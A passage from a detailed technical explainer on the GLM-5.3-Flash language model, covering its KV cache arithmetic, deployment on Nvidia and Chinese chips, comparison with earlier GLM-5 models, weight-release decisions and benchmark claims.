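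This is too much for a common type of server with eight Nvidia H200 processors, each with 141 GB of memory. GLM-5.3's weights take up about 93 GB on each processor in FP8, which leaves at most 48 GB for everything else. According to vLLM, GLM-5.3 could not run at its full context length on this hardware until the software could move part of the cache to main memory. GLM-5.3-Flash can run at its full context length on the same hardware without moving any of the cache.

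### What the 3.01 and 4.44 figures mean

According to Z.ai's documentation, GLM-5.3-Flash needs 3.01 times less attention computation and 4.44 times less KV cache than GLM-5.3. Both figures are averages per layer, not savings for the whole model. To compare models of different sizes, Z.ai calculated the computation per head and per layer, and the cache per layer in BF16.

GLM-5.3-Flash also has fewer layers, 45 instead of 78, so the savings for the whole model are larger. Both models have 64 heads per layer, which means that only the number of layers needs correcting:

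| | Per layer | Correction | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention computation | 3.01 times less | × 78/45 | 5.2 times less |
| KV cache | 4.44 times less | × 78/45 | 7.7 times less |

The cache figure agrees with the sums above. Dividing 94.2 GB by 12.55 GB gives a ratio of 7.5, and including about 2 GB of indexer data for GLM-5.3 raises the ratio to 7.7. The figure for computation is harder to reproduce because Z.ai does not state in the documentation's text which operations it counted.

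In Z.ai's comparison of four models, GLM-5.3-Flash has the lowest attention computation, but its KV cache is slightly larger than those of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Z.ai names as something to improve. These figures are again averages per layer, and Kimi K3 has 93 layers. If the two models' averages are nearly equal, Kimi K3's whole cache must be about twice as large as that of GLM-5.3-Flash. Working out how many conversations fit on a server requires the figure for the whole model.

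### How a calculator can be wrong by a factor of 123

General-purpose memory calculators often assume ordinary attention. The page on GLM-5.3-Flash by ApX, a website that estimates hardware requirements, gives a cache of 1,440 KB per token. The dimensions it lists lead to this number:

45 layers × 64 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 1,474,560 bytes

That is 1,440 KB (at 1,024 bytes per KB), which is 123 times the correct figure. The formula counts all 45 layers, although 75.6% of them use linear attention, according to the same page. It also counts separate keys and values for each head, although the heads in the other layers share one compressed vector.

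ApX estimates that a context of 8,192 tokens needs 11.25 GB of cache. It actually needs about 0.1 GB, and 11.25 GB is nearly enough for a million tokens. At the full context length, the same formula would give 1,546 GB for one conversation, which would fill eleven H200 processors even without the weights. A buyer who trusted the formula would miss the model's main advantage, its small cache.

You can find the error in a calculator's result by checking whether it counts 11 layers or 45, whether it uses the 512-number vector (`kv_lora_rank` in the configuration file) or the number of heads, and whether it divides the indexer's keys by four.

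### How much memory the weights need

The weights are usually the largest item, and their size depends on the number format.

| Format of the weights | Size in GB | Size in GiB |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 throughout | about 643 | about 599 |
| FP8, Z.ai's standard download | 328 | 306 |
| Experts in four bits | about 191 | about 178 |
| Experts in two bits | about 98 | 91 |

Quantisation reduces the number of bits used to store each value. Most developers who go below eight bits quantise only the experts, which hold nearly all the parameters, and keep attention more precise. The four-bit size in the table is from tiyuvta's copy. The two-bit size is from a Hugging Face user's notes on running the model. The user warns that two-bit experts noticeably reduce quality in long agent tasks.

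Operators can also quantise the KV cache. In SGLang's tests on Nvidia's GB300, an FP8 cache held about 1.8 times as many tokens as a BF16 cache of the same size and raised throughput by 2.9% to 5.7%. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed the same within random variation. However, GSM8K's school mathematics questions are only a few sentences long, so they don't test whether the less precise cache makes it harder for the model to find a detail among a million tokens, the length at which operators most need the extra space.

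Not all hardware offers this choice. vLLM requires a BF16 cache on Nvidia's older H100 and H200. SGLang uses BF16 by default on those processors and FP8 on the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, B300 and GB300.

### A full deployment on eight H200 processors

Nvidia's recipe for running GLM-5.3-Flash with vLLM on eight H200 processors supports the full context of 1,048,576 tokens. It uses FP8 weights and a BF16 cache, and the draft layer makes seven guesses per round. It allows up to 32 conversations at once and lets vLLM use up to 80% of each processor's memory. The recipe doesn't include the number of full-length conversations that fit, but this can be estimated from the sizes above.

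| Item on each processor | Calculation | GB |
|---|---|---|
| Memory available to vLLM | 80% of 141 | 112.8 |
| Weights | 328 / 8 | 41.0 |
| KDA states | 32 conversations × 8 copies × 0.143 / 8 | 4.6 |
| Left for KV cache and working memory | 112.8 − 41.0 − 4.6 | 67.2 |
| KV cache of one full conversation | 12 layers × 1.14 | 13.7 |

The table includes eight copies of each KDA state because vLLM normally keeps a separate state for every guessed token. It includes 12 layers of cache because the draft layer needs its own cache, assumed here to be the same size as a sparse layer's.

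Four full conversations would take up 55 GB of the remaining 67 GB and leave 12 GB for intermediate results. The same 55 GB holds 32 conversations of 131,072 tokens. The server therefore cannot reach its limits of 32 conversations and a million tokens per conversation at the same time.

Halving the hardware would reduce capacity by more than half. On four H200 processors with the same settings, the weights would take up 82 GB of each processor and the KDA states 9 GB. About 22 GB would remain, enough for one full conversation and some working memory. Adding processors reduces the share of the weights each one holds, but each conversation's cache stays the same size on every processor.

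Nvidia's other recipe for a single server uses four GB200 processors, also with FP8 weights and a BF16 cache. It does not use the draft layer, gives vLLM 92% of the memory and allows up to 256 conversations. Nvidia publishes no speeds for either recipe.

### The two memory pools

SGLang divides the memory not used by the weights into one pool for the KV cache and another for KDA states. Either pool can fill up first.

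When the KDA pool is too small, the first sign comes at startup. SGLang lowers `max_running_requests`, the number of requests it will process at the same time, even though the KV pool may be almost empty. Additional requests then wait in a queue, and users see a slow server that reports plenty of free cache. An operator can enlarge the KDA pool by raising `--mamba-full-memory-ratio` or by setting the number of states directly with `--max-mamba-cache-size`. (Mamba is an older design with a similar fixed-size state, and the settings still carry its name.)

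SGLang's default ratio of KDA state memory to KV cache memory is 0.25, which suits long agent sessions. For many short requests on smaller processors, SGLang sets the ratio to 0.9.

The pool has to hold more than one KDA state per conversation. When a user sends a new message, the server can reuse its work on the earlier text only if it has saved a state from a suitable point, so it saves states as it processes the text.

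SGLang's test on four B300 processors shows how much. A change of settings reduced the number of saved states from 1,626 to 1,144 and increased the room for tokens from 13.92 million to 17.62 million. One state thus took up as much memory as about 7,700 tokens. On that hardware, a suitable ratio is roughly

7,700 × states saved per conversation / tokens per conversation

With two saved states and 30,000 tokens, this gives about 0.5.

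The same test measured throughput with 64 simulated users of coding agents. It compared two ratios, with and without a cap of two on the states that SGLang saves along each conversation's path:

| Ratio | No cap, tokens per second | Cap of two, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 184,053 | 166,257 |
| 0.5 | 190,658 | 227,019 |

Lowering the ratio alone raised throughput by less than 4%, and the cap alone made the server slower. Doing both raised throughput by 23%, because fewer saved states left room in memory for more conversations. SGLang ran each combination once, so the small difference in the first column may be due to chance. With only four users, the tuned settings had almost no benefit.

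If both pools are too small, moving idle cached data to main memory helps. SGLang's setting for four AMD MI355X processors reserves about 750 GB of main memory for this, and the server will not start unless that much is free.

### Measured speeds at long context

Published speeds come from very different machines and tasks, so they do not form a ranking.

| Hardware and settings | Test | Result |
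|---|---|---|
| Two Nvidia L40S cards with experts in main memory, FP8 weights and cache | One conversation, no drafting | 18.3 tokens per second |
| The same machine | Processing a prompt of 68,000 tokens | 69.7 seconds |
| Four GB300, FP8 weights and cache | One request after a prompt of 8,000 tokens, no drafting | 194 tokens per second, or 341 with specialised code |
| Four B300, FP8 weights | 64 users of coding agents, with simulated drafting | 1,643 output tokens per second in total |

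The L40S figures are the most informative about context length. The Hugging Face user who measured them saw no slowdown in writing at 200,000 tokens. The design should achieve this, but a few extra milliseconds for searching a long text would hardly show on that machine. Each token already took about 55 milliseconds, largely because the CPU had to run most of the experts. On four GB300 processors, where a token takes 3 to 5 milliseconds, the same few milliseconds would be obvious.

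The main obstacle on the L40S machine was the time it took to read a long prompt. The software could not reuse earlier work between turns, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens would need about 100 seconds of processing before every answer. The user cut the time for the 68,000-token prompt from 85 to 69.7 seconds by processing it in larger pieces. Even larger pieces made the cards run out of memory, because the software had no efficient code for the model's hyper-connections on that type of card.

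In the B300 test, most of the 227,019 tokens per second were text the server had already processed, because 92% of the input came from the cache. The processors handled about 18,000 new input tokens and wrote 1,643 output tokens per second. SGLang also set the draft layer's success rate in advance instead of measuring it, so speeds on real traffic could be higher or lower.

Nobody appears to have published GLM-5.3-Flash's speed with a full context window. An operator who plans to offer a million-token context should measure it, since the indexer's computation still grows with the length of the text.

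### How Z.ai adapted the model to Chinese chips

Z.ai's Chinese chips have limited memory, so the company built its own serving software on top of SGLang, with help from an agent that runs on GLM-5.3. Encoding, prefill and decode run on separate pools of chips, and the company can enlarge each pool independently. Several other techniques save memory or reduce how much data the chips move.

Z.ai stores the weights as eight-bit integers (INT8) and also converts the vectors it multiplies with them to eight bits, a combination known as W8A8. The cache mixes INT8, FP8 and BF16. If the cache used only eight-bit formats, a full conversation would take 6.3 GB instead of 12.5 GB.

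During decode, the software normally reads the whole KDA state for each new token, updates it and writes it back. *ReplaySSM* describes a way to avoid most of these writes. The software stores the new tokens' keys and values in a small buffer, computes each output from the old state and the buffer, and merges the buffer into the state only when the buffer is full. The results are the same apart from rounding.

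The sizes of GLM-5.3-Flash show why this is worthwhile. The table lists how much data one conversation moves for each new token, assuming a four-byte state and a BF16 cache.

| Tokens in context | KDA state, read and written | Selected vectors in the sparse layers | Indexer keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 285 MB | 23 MB | 6 MB |
| 131,072 | 285 MB | 23 MB | 92 MB |
| 1,048,576 | 285 MB | 23 MB | 738 MB |

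In contexts of up to about 370,000 tokens, the KDA state causes more memory traffic than everything the sparse layers read. ReplaySSM removes nearly half of the state's traffic. It also reduces the overhead of drafting, because the software can delete a rejected guess from the buffer instead of keeping a separate state for every guess. On Nvidia's B300, other models with similar layers decoded up to 1.48 times as fast with ReplaySSM when they didn't use drafting, and 1.87 to 1.96 times as fast when they did. Z.ai has not published the gain for GLM-5.3-Flash on its own chips.

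With **Layer Split**, each chip stores the KV cache for only some layers, instead of a full copy, and sends it to the other chips shortly before they need it. According to openclaweco, a news site that summarises Z.ai's account, the chips send the cache while the indexer is working, so this causes little delay. Layer Split raised throughput by 10% to 132% with GLM-5.1, an earlier model. In a group of eight chips, each would store the cache for at most two of GLM-5.3-Flash's 11 sparse layers. For a full conversation in BF16, that is at most 2.3 GB per chip instead of 12.5 GB.

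In its Chinese announcement, which DoNews reproduces, Z.ai describes the approach as using more computation to reduce memory traffic and more communication to save memory space. ReplaySSM is an example of the first, and Layer Split is an example of the second. Z.ai says that these and the other changes together made the service three times as fast as its first version on the same chips.

Z.ai has not published this software in full, but vLLM's guide for Ascend chips shows that the model can run at its full context length on Huawei hardware. One Atlas 800I A3 server, with 16 chip units of 64 GB each, handles 1,048,576 tokens with W8A8 weights and an INT8 cache. Once the weights are loaded, each unit has room for about five full-length conversations, minus the memory the software needs for intermediate results. The guide's basic setup for two of the older A2 servers together limits the context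 to 133,120 tokens.

The guide's larger setup uses one A3 server for prefill and another for decode. The decode server divides its 16 units into eight pairs, and each pair serves its own conversations. The server therefore keeps two copies of each conversation's cache instead of 16, which leaves space for many more conversations. In this setup, the model scored 89.9 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 78.4 on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the image test MMMU. The model evidently still works in the eight-bit formats, but the guide gives no scores for the unquantised model under the same conditions, so it is unknown whether quantisation lowers the scores, or by how much.

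### The claims about 100,000 chips and cost

Sources differ on the number of chips. Z.ai's English documentation gives it as "tens of thousands". *10万张国产卡撑起智谱新模型线上流量* (吕, 2026), a brief report in the business outlet Yicai, states that the company officially confirmed on 27 August that the number was 100,000. *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026), from the state-run China.org.cn, also attributes that number to the company. LatePost reports more than 100,000 without naming a source.

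龙's *智谱新模型“牛来”跑在10万国产卡上，SemiAnalaysis评价“英伟达护城河再受考验”* attributes the figure of over 100,000 to Z.ai's technical document, but neither the English documentation nor the Chinese text on DoNews contains it. The number most likely still comes from the company, since 吕 reports that it was officially confirmed, but nobody outside the company has checked it.

It is also unclear which chips these are. LatePost names Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon as possible suppliers, and Z.ai declined to comment. A hundred thousand of Huawei's best chips would be a very different resource from a mixture of older chips from three companies.

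The claim about cost comes from Z.ai alone. Its documentation says that the optimised service reached "hardware efficiency and per-token cost comparable to mainstream NVIDIA GPUs". SemiAnalysis repeated this in a post on X, which 龙 quotes, but did not present measurements of its own. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know

- which Chinese chip Z.ai used and what it paid for it
- which Nvidia processor counts as "mainstream"
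- how many tokens per second each chip handles, at what context length and with how much of the input cached
- how much electricity the chips and their cooling use.

Z.ai has published none of this, and it can't be inferred from the traffic in the anonymous test. 吕 reports 62 trillion tokens, which over a week on 100,000 chips comes to about 1,000 tokens per second per chip. Cached input probably makes up most of those tokens, and the chips may have been idle much of the time. The volume is also uncertain, since 龙 gives both 50 trillion tokens in five days and 100 trillion per day.

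Alderson makes the most detailed objection in *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means*. He assumes that the chips are Huawei's because he considers no other supplier plausible at this scale. He estimates that the Huawei 910C, with 96 GB of memory, runs at about 60% of the speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100. He guesses that Chinese chips produce about a fifth as many tokens for the same electricity as Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin. Electricity is usually 10% to 20% of the cost of running such processors, and he expects the lower efficiency to raise that share to about half.

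His figures are compatible with Z.ai's claim. If electricity makes up 15% of the Nvidia budget, using five times as much would take up 75% of that budget, and the Chinese hardware would have to cost about 70% less for the same output to reach the same total. That would be hard against Rubin, but the efficiency gap with an H100 or H200 is much smaller, and a lower purchase price could plausibly offset it. "Mainstream" may well refer to those older processors, in which case Z.ai could be right about cost even though Chinese chips remain far behind Nvidia's latest.

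## How to compare the design with earlier GLM-5 models

Z.ai released GLM-5, GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 between February and August 2026. These four large text models share the same basic network, but GLM-5.3-Flash has a different one. The table starts with GLM-4.5, the 2025 model that Z.ai uses as a reference point for both designs.

| | GLM-4.5 | GLM-5 | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
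|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2025 | February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 | 26 August 2026 |
| Total parameters (billions) | 355 | 744 | 744 | 743 | 743 | 320 |
| Active parameters (billions) | 32 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 18 |
| Layers | 92 | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 | 45 |
| Hidden size (numbers per token vector) | 5,120 | 6,144 | 6,144 | 6,144 | 6,144 | 4,096 |
| Routed experts per MoE layer | 160 | 256 | 256 | 256 | 256 | 288 |
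| Attention | Full | Sparse | Sparse | Sparse, shared indexers | Sparse, shared indexers | 34 linear layers, 11 sparse |
| Context window (tokens) | 131,072 | 202,752 | about 200,000 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Pre-training tokens (trillions) | 23 | 28.5 | 28.5 | at least 28.5 | at least 28.5 | 30 |
| Input | Text | Text | Text | Text | Text | Text, images, video |
| Licence | MIT | MIT | Open weights | Open weights | Open weights | MIT |

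All six models use eight routed experts and one shared expert per MoE layer for each token. GLM-5's dimensions come from a copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face. Z.ai's code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 at the same size as GLM-5, and vLLM's *zai-org/GLM-5.3* describes GLM-5.3's architecture as identical to GLM-5.2's. Z.ai gives no separate training token count for GLM-5.2, though its longer context presumably required extra training.

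Published parameter totals for the large models range from 743 to 754 billion, mainly because some include the draft layer. One GLM-5 expert has 3 × 6,144 × 2,048 parameters, or 37.7 million. If the first three layers have no experts, as in GLM-5.3-Flash, the other 75 hold 724.8 billion parameters in routed experts. Attention and the remaining parts bring the total to 743.9 billion, and the draft layer adds about 10 billion. The 754 billion in *Z.ai's GLM-5.1 evaluates interim results and may change its approach* therefore includes the draft layer. GLM-5.2 has fewer indexers, which lowers both totals by about half a billion. vLLM lists the lower total, 743 billion, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives the higher one, 753 billion.

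The technical report *GLM-5* gives 80 layers, but the configuration file gives 78. By the same sum, a model with 80 layers would have about 764 billion parameters, which is too many, so 78 is right.

### GLM-5: more experts and sparse attention

GLM-5 has twice as many parameters as GLM-4.5 but only a quarter more active ones. Z.ai raised the number of experts per layer from 160 to 256 but still used eight for each token. It also cut the number of layers, because chips that split a layer's experts between them have to exchange data at every layer.

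GLM-4.5 used grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key and value. GLM-5 replaced it with MLA, which stores less for each token. In Z.ai's trials, MLA at first did worse than grouped-query attention, scoring 33.5 compared with 38.5 on the programming test HumanEval. Z.ai then adjusted the training algorithm to treat each head's matrices separately, which recovered part of the loss on HumanEval and most of it on other tests.

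Z.ai then added sparse attention to the nearly finished base model. It trained the indexers for 1,000 steps and the whole model for another 20 billion tokens, about a fiftieth of what DeepSeek had used for the same conversion. On four retrieval and reading tests at 128,000 tokens, the sparse version scored the same on one, higher on two and 3.3 points lower on HotpotQA, where the answer depends on several passages. According to the report, sparse attention cuts attention computation on long sequences by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

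Z.ai also tried linear attention at this stage and decided against it. It replaced the attention in half the layers of GLM-9B, an older 40-layer model, and trained each version on 190 billion more tokens.

| Attention in the replaced layers | RULER at 128,000 tokens | RepoQA at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None replaced (full attention) | 75.3 | 65.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 64.0 | 56.2 |
| SimpleGDN, Z.ai's simplified version | 67.0 | 58.5 |
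| Sliding window, layers chosen by search | 69.6 | 51.2 |

In RepoQA, the model must find a function in a large body of code. Both linear versions lost 7 to 11 points on these tests, although half of the layers still had full attention. SimpleGDN gained 4.5 points on a test of learning from examples in the prompt, so the loss was mainly in exact retrieval.

Six months later, Z.ai put linear attention in three quarters of GLM-5.3-Flash's layers. The two decisions are compatible because the GLM-9B experiment converted a finished model, whereas Z.ai trained GLM-5.3-Flash with linear attention from the start. The report attributes the GLM-9B loss to information that disappears during conversion. KDA also handles long texts better than Gated DeltaNet because of its separate forgetting rates. But Z.ai has not published these retrieval tests for the new model, so nobody outside the company can tell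 whether the gap has closed.

### GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.3: one network, improved in steps

GLM-5.1 differs from GLM-5 only in the training done after the base model. TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026) describes it as a refinement of GLM-5 that can work on one programming task for up to eight hours. According to its repository, Z.ai made the change because GLM-5 made quick early progress on long tasks and then stalled, even with more time.

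Long tasks also produce long contexts, and GLM-5.2 raised the context limit to 1,048,576 tokens. At that length, the indexers would account for most of the model's computation. Z.ai therefore introduced IndexShare, which uses one indexer for every four layers. One layer in each group searches the text and selects 2,048 tokens. The other three attend to the same tokens, but use their own stored vectors and attention weights. The IndexCache paper describes the same approach of reusing a selection across layers.

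Z.ai says the saving is 2.9 times fewer operations per token at a context length of one million tokens. The table gives estimates to check this figure and adds GLM-5.3-Flash. The estimates count two operations per active parameter and assume 20 indexers in GLM-5.2. The first column is hypothetical beyond 202,752 tokens, where GLM-5's context window ends.

| Operations for one new token (billions) | GLM-5 | GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
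|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 82 | 81 | 33 |
| Attention over selected tokens | 22 | 22 | 3 |
| Indexers at 131,072 tokens | 84 | 21 | 3 |
| Indexers at 1,048,576 tokens | 670 | 172 | 24 |
| Total at 131,072 tokens | 188 | 124 | 40 |
| Total at 1,048,576 tokens | 774 | 275 | 60 |

The totals at full length differ by a factor of 2.8, close to Z.ai's figure. Sharing restricts the model because the four layers in a group can no longer select different tokens. The repository includes no accuracy comparison with and without IndexShare.

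GLM-5.2 also made better use of its draft layer. vLLM's *zai-org/GLM-5.2* raises the number of guesses per round from three to five.

GLM-5.3 has the same architecture as GLM-5.2. Z.ai's model card, reproduced by Coder40-95 in *GLM-5.3-GGUF*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Comparing the two models therefore shows what post-training can do, and an operator can replace one with the other on the same hardware.

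### Why GLM-5.3-Flash is not a cut-down GLM-5.3

Pruning makes a model smaller by deleting parts of it. GLM-5.3-Flash cannot be just a pruned GLM-5.3, because it has more routed experts per layer, 288 compared with 256. Deleting layers or experts would also have left its token vectors at GLM-5.3's length of 6,144 numbers, but they have 4,096.

Three quarters of GLM-5.3-Flash's layers contain KDA weights that have no counterpart in GLM-5.3, and its hyper-connections and vision encoder are also new. Serving software treats the two models as separate architectures. GLM-5.3 shares its structure with *GLM-5.2*, which Hugging Face labels `glm_moe_dsa`, while vcruz305 had to register GLM-5.3-Flash as `glm5next`.

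The designs are alike in their settings. Both have 64 attention heads, an inner width of 2,048 in each expert, compressed vectors of 512 numbers and indexers with 32 heads that select 2,048 tokens. This is why Raschka describes the expert layers as a scaled-down version of GLM-5.2's. Z.ai reused dimensions it had already tested, but that doesn't mean it reused the learned weights.

Distillation is harder to rule out from the files, because it trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's output, and the smaller model can have any architecture. Z.ai describes a new base model trained on its own 30-trillion-token corpus, and GLM-5.3 came out in the same month, too late to have been the teacher for most of that training. Z.ai could still have used answers from GLM-5.3 or another model in post-training, but it has not described that stage in enough detail to tell.

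### Which savings come from size, depth and attention

The share of parameters active for each token fell from 9.0% in GLM-4.5 to 5.4% in GLM-5 and is 5.6% in GLM-5.3-Flash. Most of the gain in sparsity came with GLM-5. GLM-5.3-Flash's share appears higher than GLM-5's only because Z.ai's rounded figures include slightly different parts of each model. A strict count without the draft layer gives 5.5% for GLM-5 and 5.3% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

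For each token, GLM-5.3-Flash uses about the same fraction of its model as GLM-5.3 does, but the model is smaller. The experts that process one token have 25.5 billion parameters in GLM-5.3 and 9.5 billion in GLM-5.3-Flash, a reduction by a factor of 2.7. This reduction comes from having 42 MoE layers instead of 75 (a factor of 1.8) and narrower token vectors (a factor of 1.5).

The whole saving relative to GLM-4.5 comes from having fewer layers. The new model's experts are slightly larger, at 25.2 million parameters instead of 23.6 million, but each token passes through fewer than half as many MoE layers. Z.ai kept the total parameter count similar by storing almost twice as many experts in each layer. Having fewer layers also reduces the number of operations that must run in sequence before the model produces the next token.

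The savings from attention grow with the length of the text. On short prompts, GLM-5.3-Flash needs a little over a third of GLM-5.3's operations, mainly because it is smaller. At a million tokens, it needs 22%. Its indexers do about a seventh of the work, because there are 11 instead of 20 and IndexPool gives each one a quarter as many entries to score. The effect of attention is clearer in memory use, because the KV cache is 7.7 times smaller while the total parameter count is only 2.3 times smaller.

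### Which model suits which job

| Need | Model to try first | Reason in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Images or video on your own hardware | GLM-5.3-Flash | The only one of the six with a vision encoder |
| Long contexts for many users | GLM-5.3-Flash | Small KV cache and little search work |
| Difficult text-only work with ample hardware | GLM-5.3 | 2.3 times the stored and 2.4 times the active parameters |
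| Many exact details from a long text | GLM-5.3, after a test | About 20 separate searches per token instead of 11 |
| Quick answers without reasoning | GLM-5.2 | Users can turn reasoning off |

The fourth choice is the least certain because no published test compares how well the two models find scattered details. GLM-5.3 searches more often and scores every token individually, which should help it find them.

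The choice between GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash may depend on hardware before design. A copy of GLM-5.3 with four-bit experts takes up about 465 GB, compared with 191 GB for GLM-5.3-Flash. vLLM recommends eight B200 processors, with 180 GB of memory each, to run GLM-5.3 with its full context window. According to Z.ai's documentation, subscribers get three times as much quota with GLM-5.3-Flash as with GLM-5.3, which reflects the difference in cost.

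GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 need as much memory for their weights as GLM-5.3 but have a shorter context window. The main reason to install them now is to reproduce older results.

Z.ai's *Model Overview* also lists GLM-5.3-FlashX, with the same description and limits as GLM-5.3-Flash. The X probably means a faster service for the same model, as it did in the GLM-4.5 series, rather than a different design.

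### How Z.ai released the weights

Z.ai published GLM-5.3-Flash's weights the day it announced the model. It held back GLM-5.3's weights because of cybersecurity risk, as the education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

According to the model card, the model's ability to attack software grew faster than Z.ai expected as the company scaled up post-training. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 of 869 tasks within two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. A company that serves a model itself can block dangerous requests or close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without those controls, and the company cannot take the files back.

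The weights have since come out, and developers have converted them to other formats. The model card describes the attack capability but no added safeguards, so it is unclear what, if anything, Z.ai changed during the delay.

The download names also changed. For GLM-5.2, the plain name refers to the BF16 weights and the FP8 version has a suffix. GLM-5.3 reverses this, so a script that changes only the version number downloads a different format.

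The February model card, *GLM-5*, and the card for GLM-5.3-Flash both specify the MIT licence. The term "open weights" does not in itself include the right to sell a service based on a model, so companies that want to do this with GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 should read the licence file in the repository first.

### Whether later models kept the new design

GLM-5.4, which Z.ai announced on 23 November 2026, did not adopt the hybrid design. It goes back to the GLM-5 base model and adds computation instead of removing it. Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, explains how it works:

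1. The first 26 layers process the token once.
2. Layers 27 to 54 process it twice with the same weights.
3. The last 24 layers process it once.

A token thus passes through 106 layers, although the model stores only 78. Based on GLM-5's dimensions, this takes about a third more arithmetic per token. Z.ai added a gate to control how much each pass changes the token's vector, because the vector's values otherwise grew from pass to pass. The second pass reuses the first pass's selection of earlier tokens, so the computation needed for the search does not double.

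Like GLM-5.3-Flash, GLM-5.4 has vision and a million-token context, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). But GLM-5 accepted only text. If GLM-5 is GLM-5.4's only base, Z.ai must have added vision after the original pre-training, and GLM-5.4 is not natively multimodal in the way GLM-5.3-Flash is.

For GLM-5.4, Z.ai published a comparison that tests one design change almost in isolation. It trained a 30-billion-parameter model with and without the loop, and the looped version did better on all five tests, with about 10% more training computation. The experiment does not show how much the loop adds at full size. No comparison of this kind is available for GLM-5.3-Flash.

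Z.ai again opened access in stages. Subscribers to its coding plan could use GLM-5.4 immediately, but API access was delayed pending a safety assessment, according to 罗's *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (2026). The API opened on 2 December at the previous model's price, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). Z.ai plans to publish the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening", according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026).

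Z.ai may still be pursuing the hybrid design despite returning to the older base. Continuing to train an existing model costs far less than pre-training a new one of the same size, and in August Z.ai wrote that it was already scaling the GLM-5.3-Flash recipe to larger models. GLM-5.5 will probably be a better indication of whether Z.ai is keeping the hybrid. *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) reports that Zhipu's management expected to release GLM-5.5 in December with about 3 trillion parameters, four times the size of the current base. A model of that size needs a new base, which would let Z.ai use linear attention from the start, but the company has not disclosed GLM-5.5's architecture.

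## How to judge the performance claims

When it released GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.ai made four headline claims about its performance. An outside tester measured only the first.

- The model scores 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at a discounted $0.045 per task. Z.ai's documentation says this level used to cost about ten times as much.
- It scores 63.4 on DeepSWE, compared with 46.2 for GLM-5.2.
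- It scores 48.8 on AutomationBench, compared with 26.2 for GLM-5.2.
- It scores 29.0 on Z.ai Code Bench, compared with 29.5 for Claude Opus 4.8.

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several tests that Artificial Analysis runs itself. In version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave half the weight to agent work: professional tasks (20%), command-line work (16%) and customer support for a bank (14%). The other half covers science, programming, factual knowledge and long documents. Z.ai quotes results from version 4.1.1, which uses the same tests but a newer grading model.

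In DeepSWE, a model has to complete a software-engineering task in an existing codebase. In AutomationBench, from the automation company Zapier, it has to carry out office workflows across simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Z.ai Code Bench is private, so nobody outside Z.ai can repeat the test.

The table gives most of the coding and agent results in Z.ai's launch chart, as Eden AI reproduces them. The GLM-5.2 score on Code Bench comes from Z.ai's material on GLM-5.3.

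| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.3-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best rival in the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | Z.ai | 84.3 | 81.0 | 85.0 | GPT-5.6 Terra, 87.4 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Z.ai | 63.4 | 46.2 | 58.0 | GPT-5.6 Terra, 69.6 |
| NL2Repo (writing a whole code project) | Z.ai | 56.3 | 48.9 | 69.7 | Claude Opus 4.8, 69.7 |
| Z.ai Code Bench v1.0 | Z.ai | 29.0 | 23.4 | 29.5 | Claude Opus 4.8, 29.5 |
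| AutomationBench v1.0.6 | Z.ai | 48.8 | 26.2 | 41.0 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 52.3 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Not stated | 26.3 | 20.4 | 27.0 | GPT-5.6 Terra, 28.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | Z.ai | 55.3 | 54.7 | 57.9 | Claude Opus 4.8, 57.9 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks, Elo rating) | Artificial Analysis | 1,773 | 1,504 | 1,582 | DeepSeek-V4-Vision-Exp, 1,675 |

GLM-5.3-Flash beats GLM-5.2 on every test, though by less than a point on Humanity's Last Exam. Z.ai's statement that it approaches Claude Opus 4.8 "overall" is fair as an average, but the gap varies widely between tests. GLM-5.3-Flash is 13 points behind on NL2Repo and almost 8 ahead on AutomationBench. Opus 4.8 was also an easier model to compete with, because Anthropic had already replaced it with Claude Opus 5.

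The GDPval-AA result is the most impressive in the table, and Z.ai did not produce it. Judges compare two models' work on the same task without knowing which model did which, and their choices are converted into Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, GLM-5.3-Flash's 191-point lead over Opus 4.8 means judges would choose its work about three times out of four. The judges are other AI models, so the rating reflects their choices rather than people's.

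### How test conditions can change a score

An agent test measures a model together with its harness, the program that gives the model tools and returns their results. The footnotes of Z.ai's model card, which vcruz305 reproduces, show that the conditions differ from test to test.

| Test | Harness | Time limit | Context limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | mini-swe-agent | 6 hours | 400,000 |
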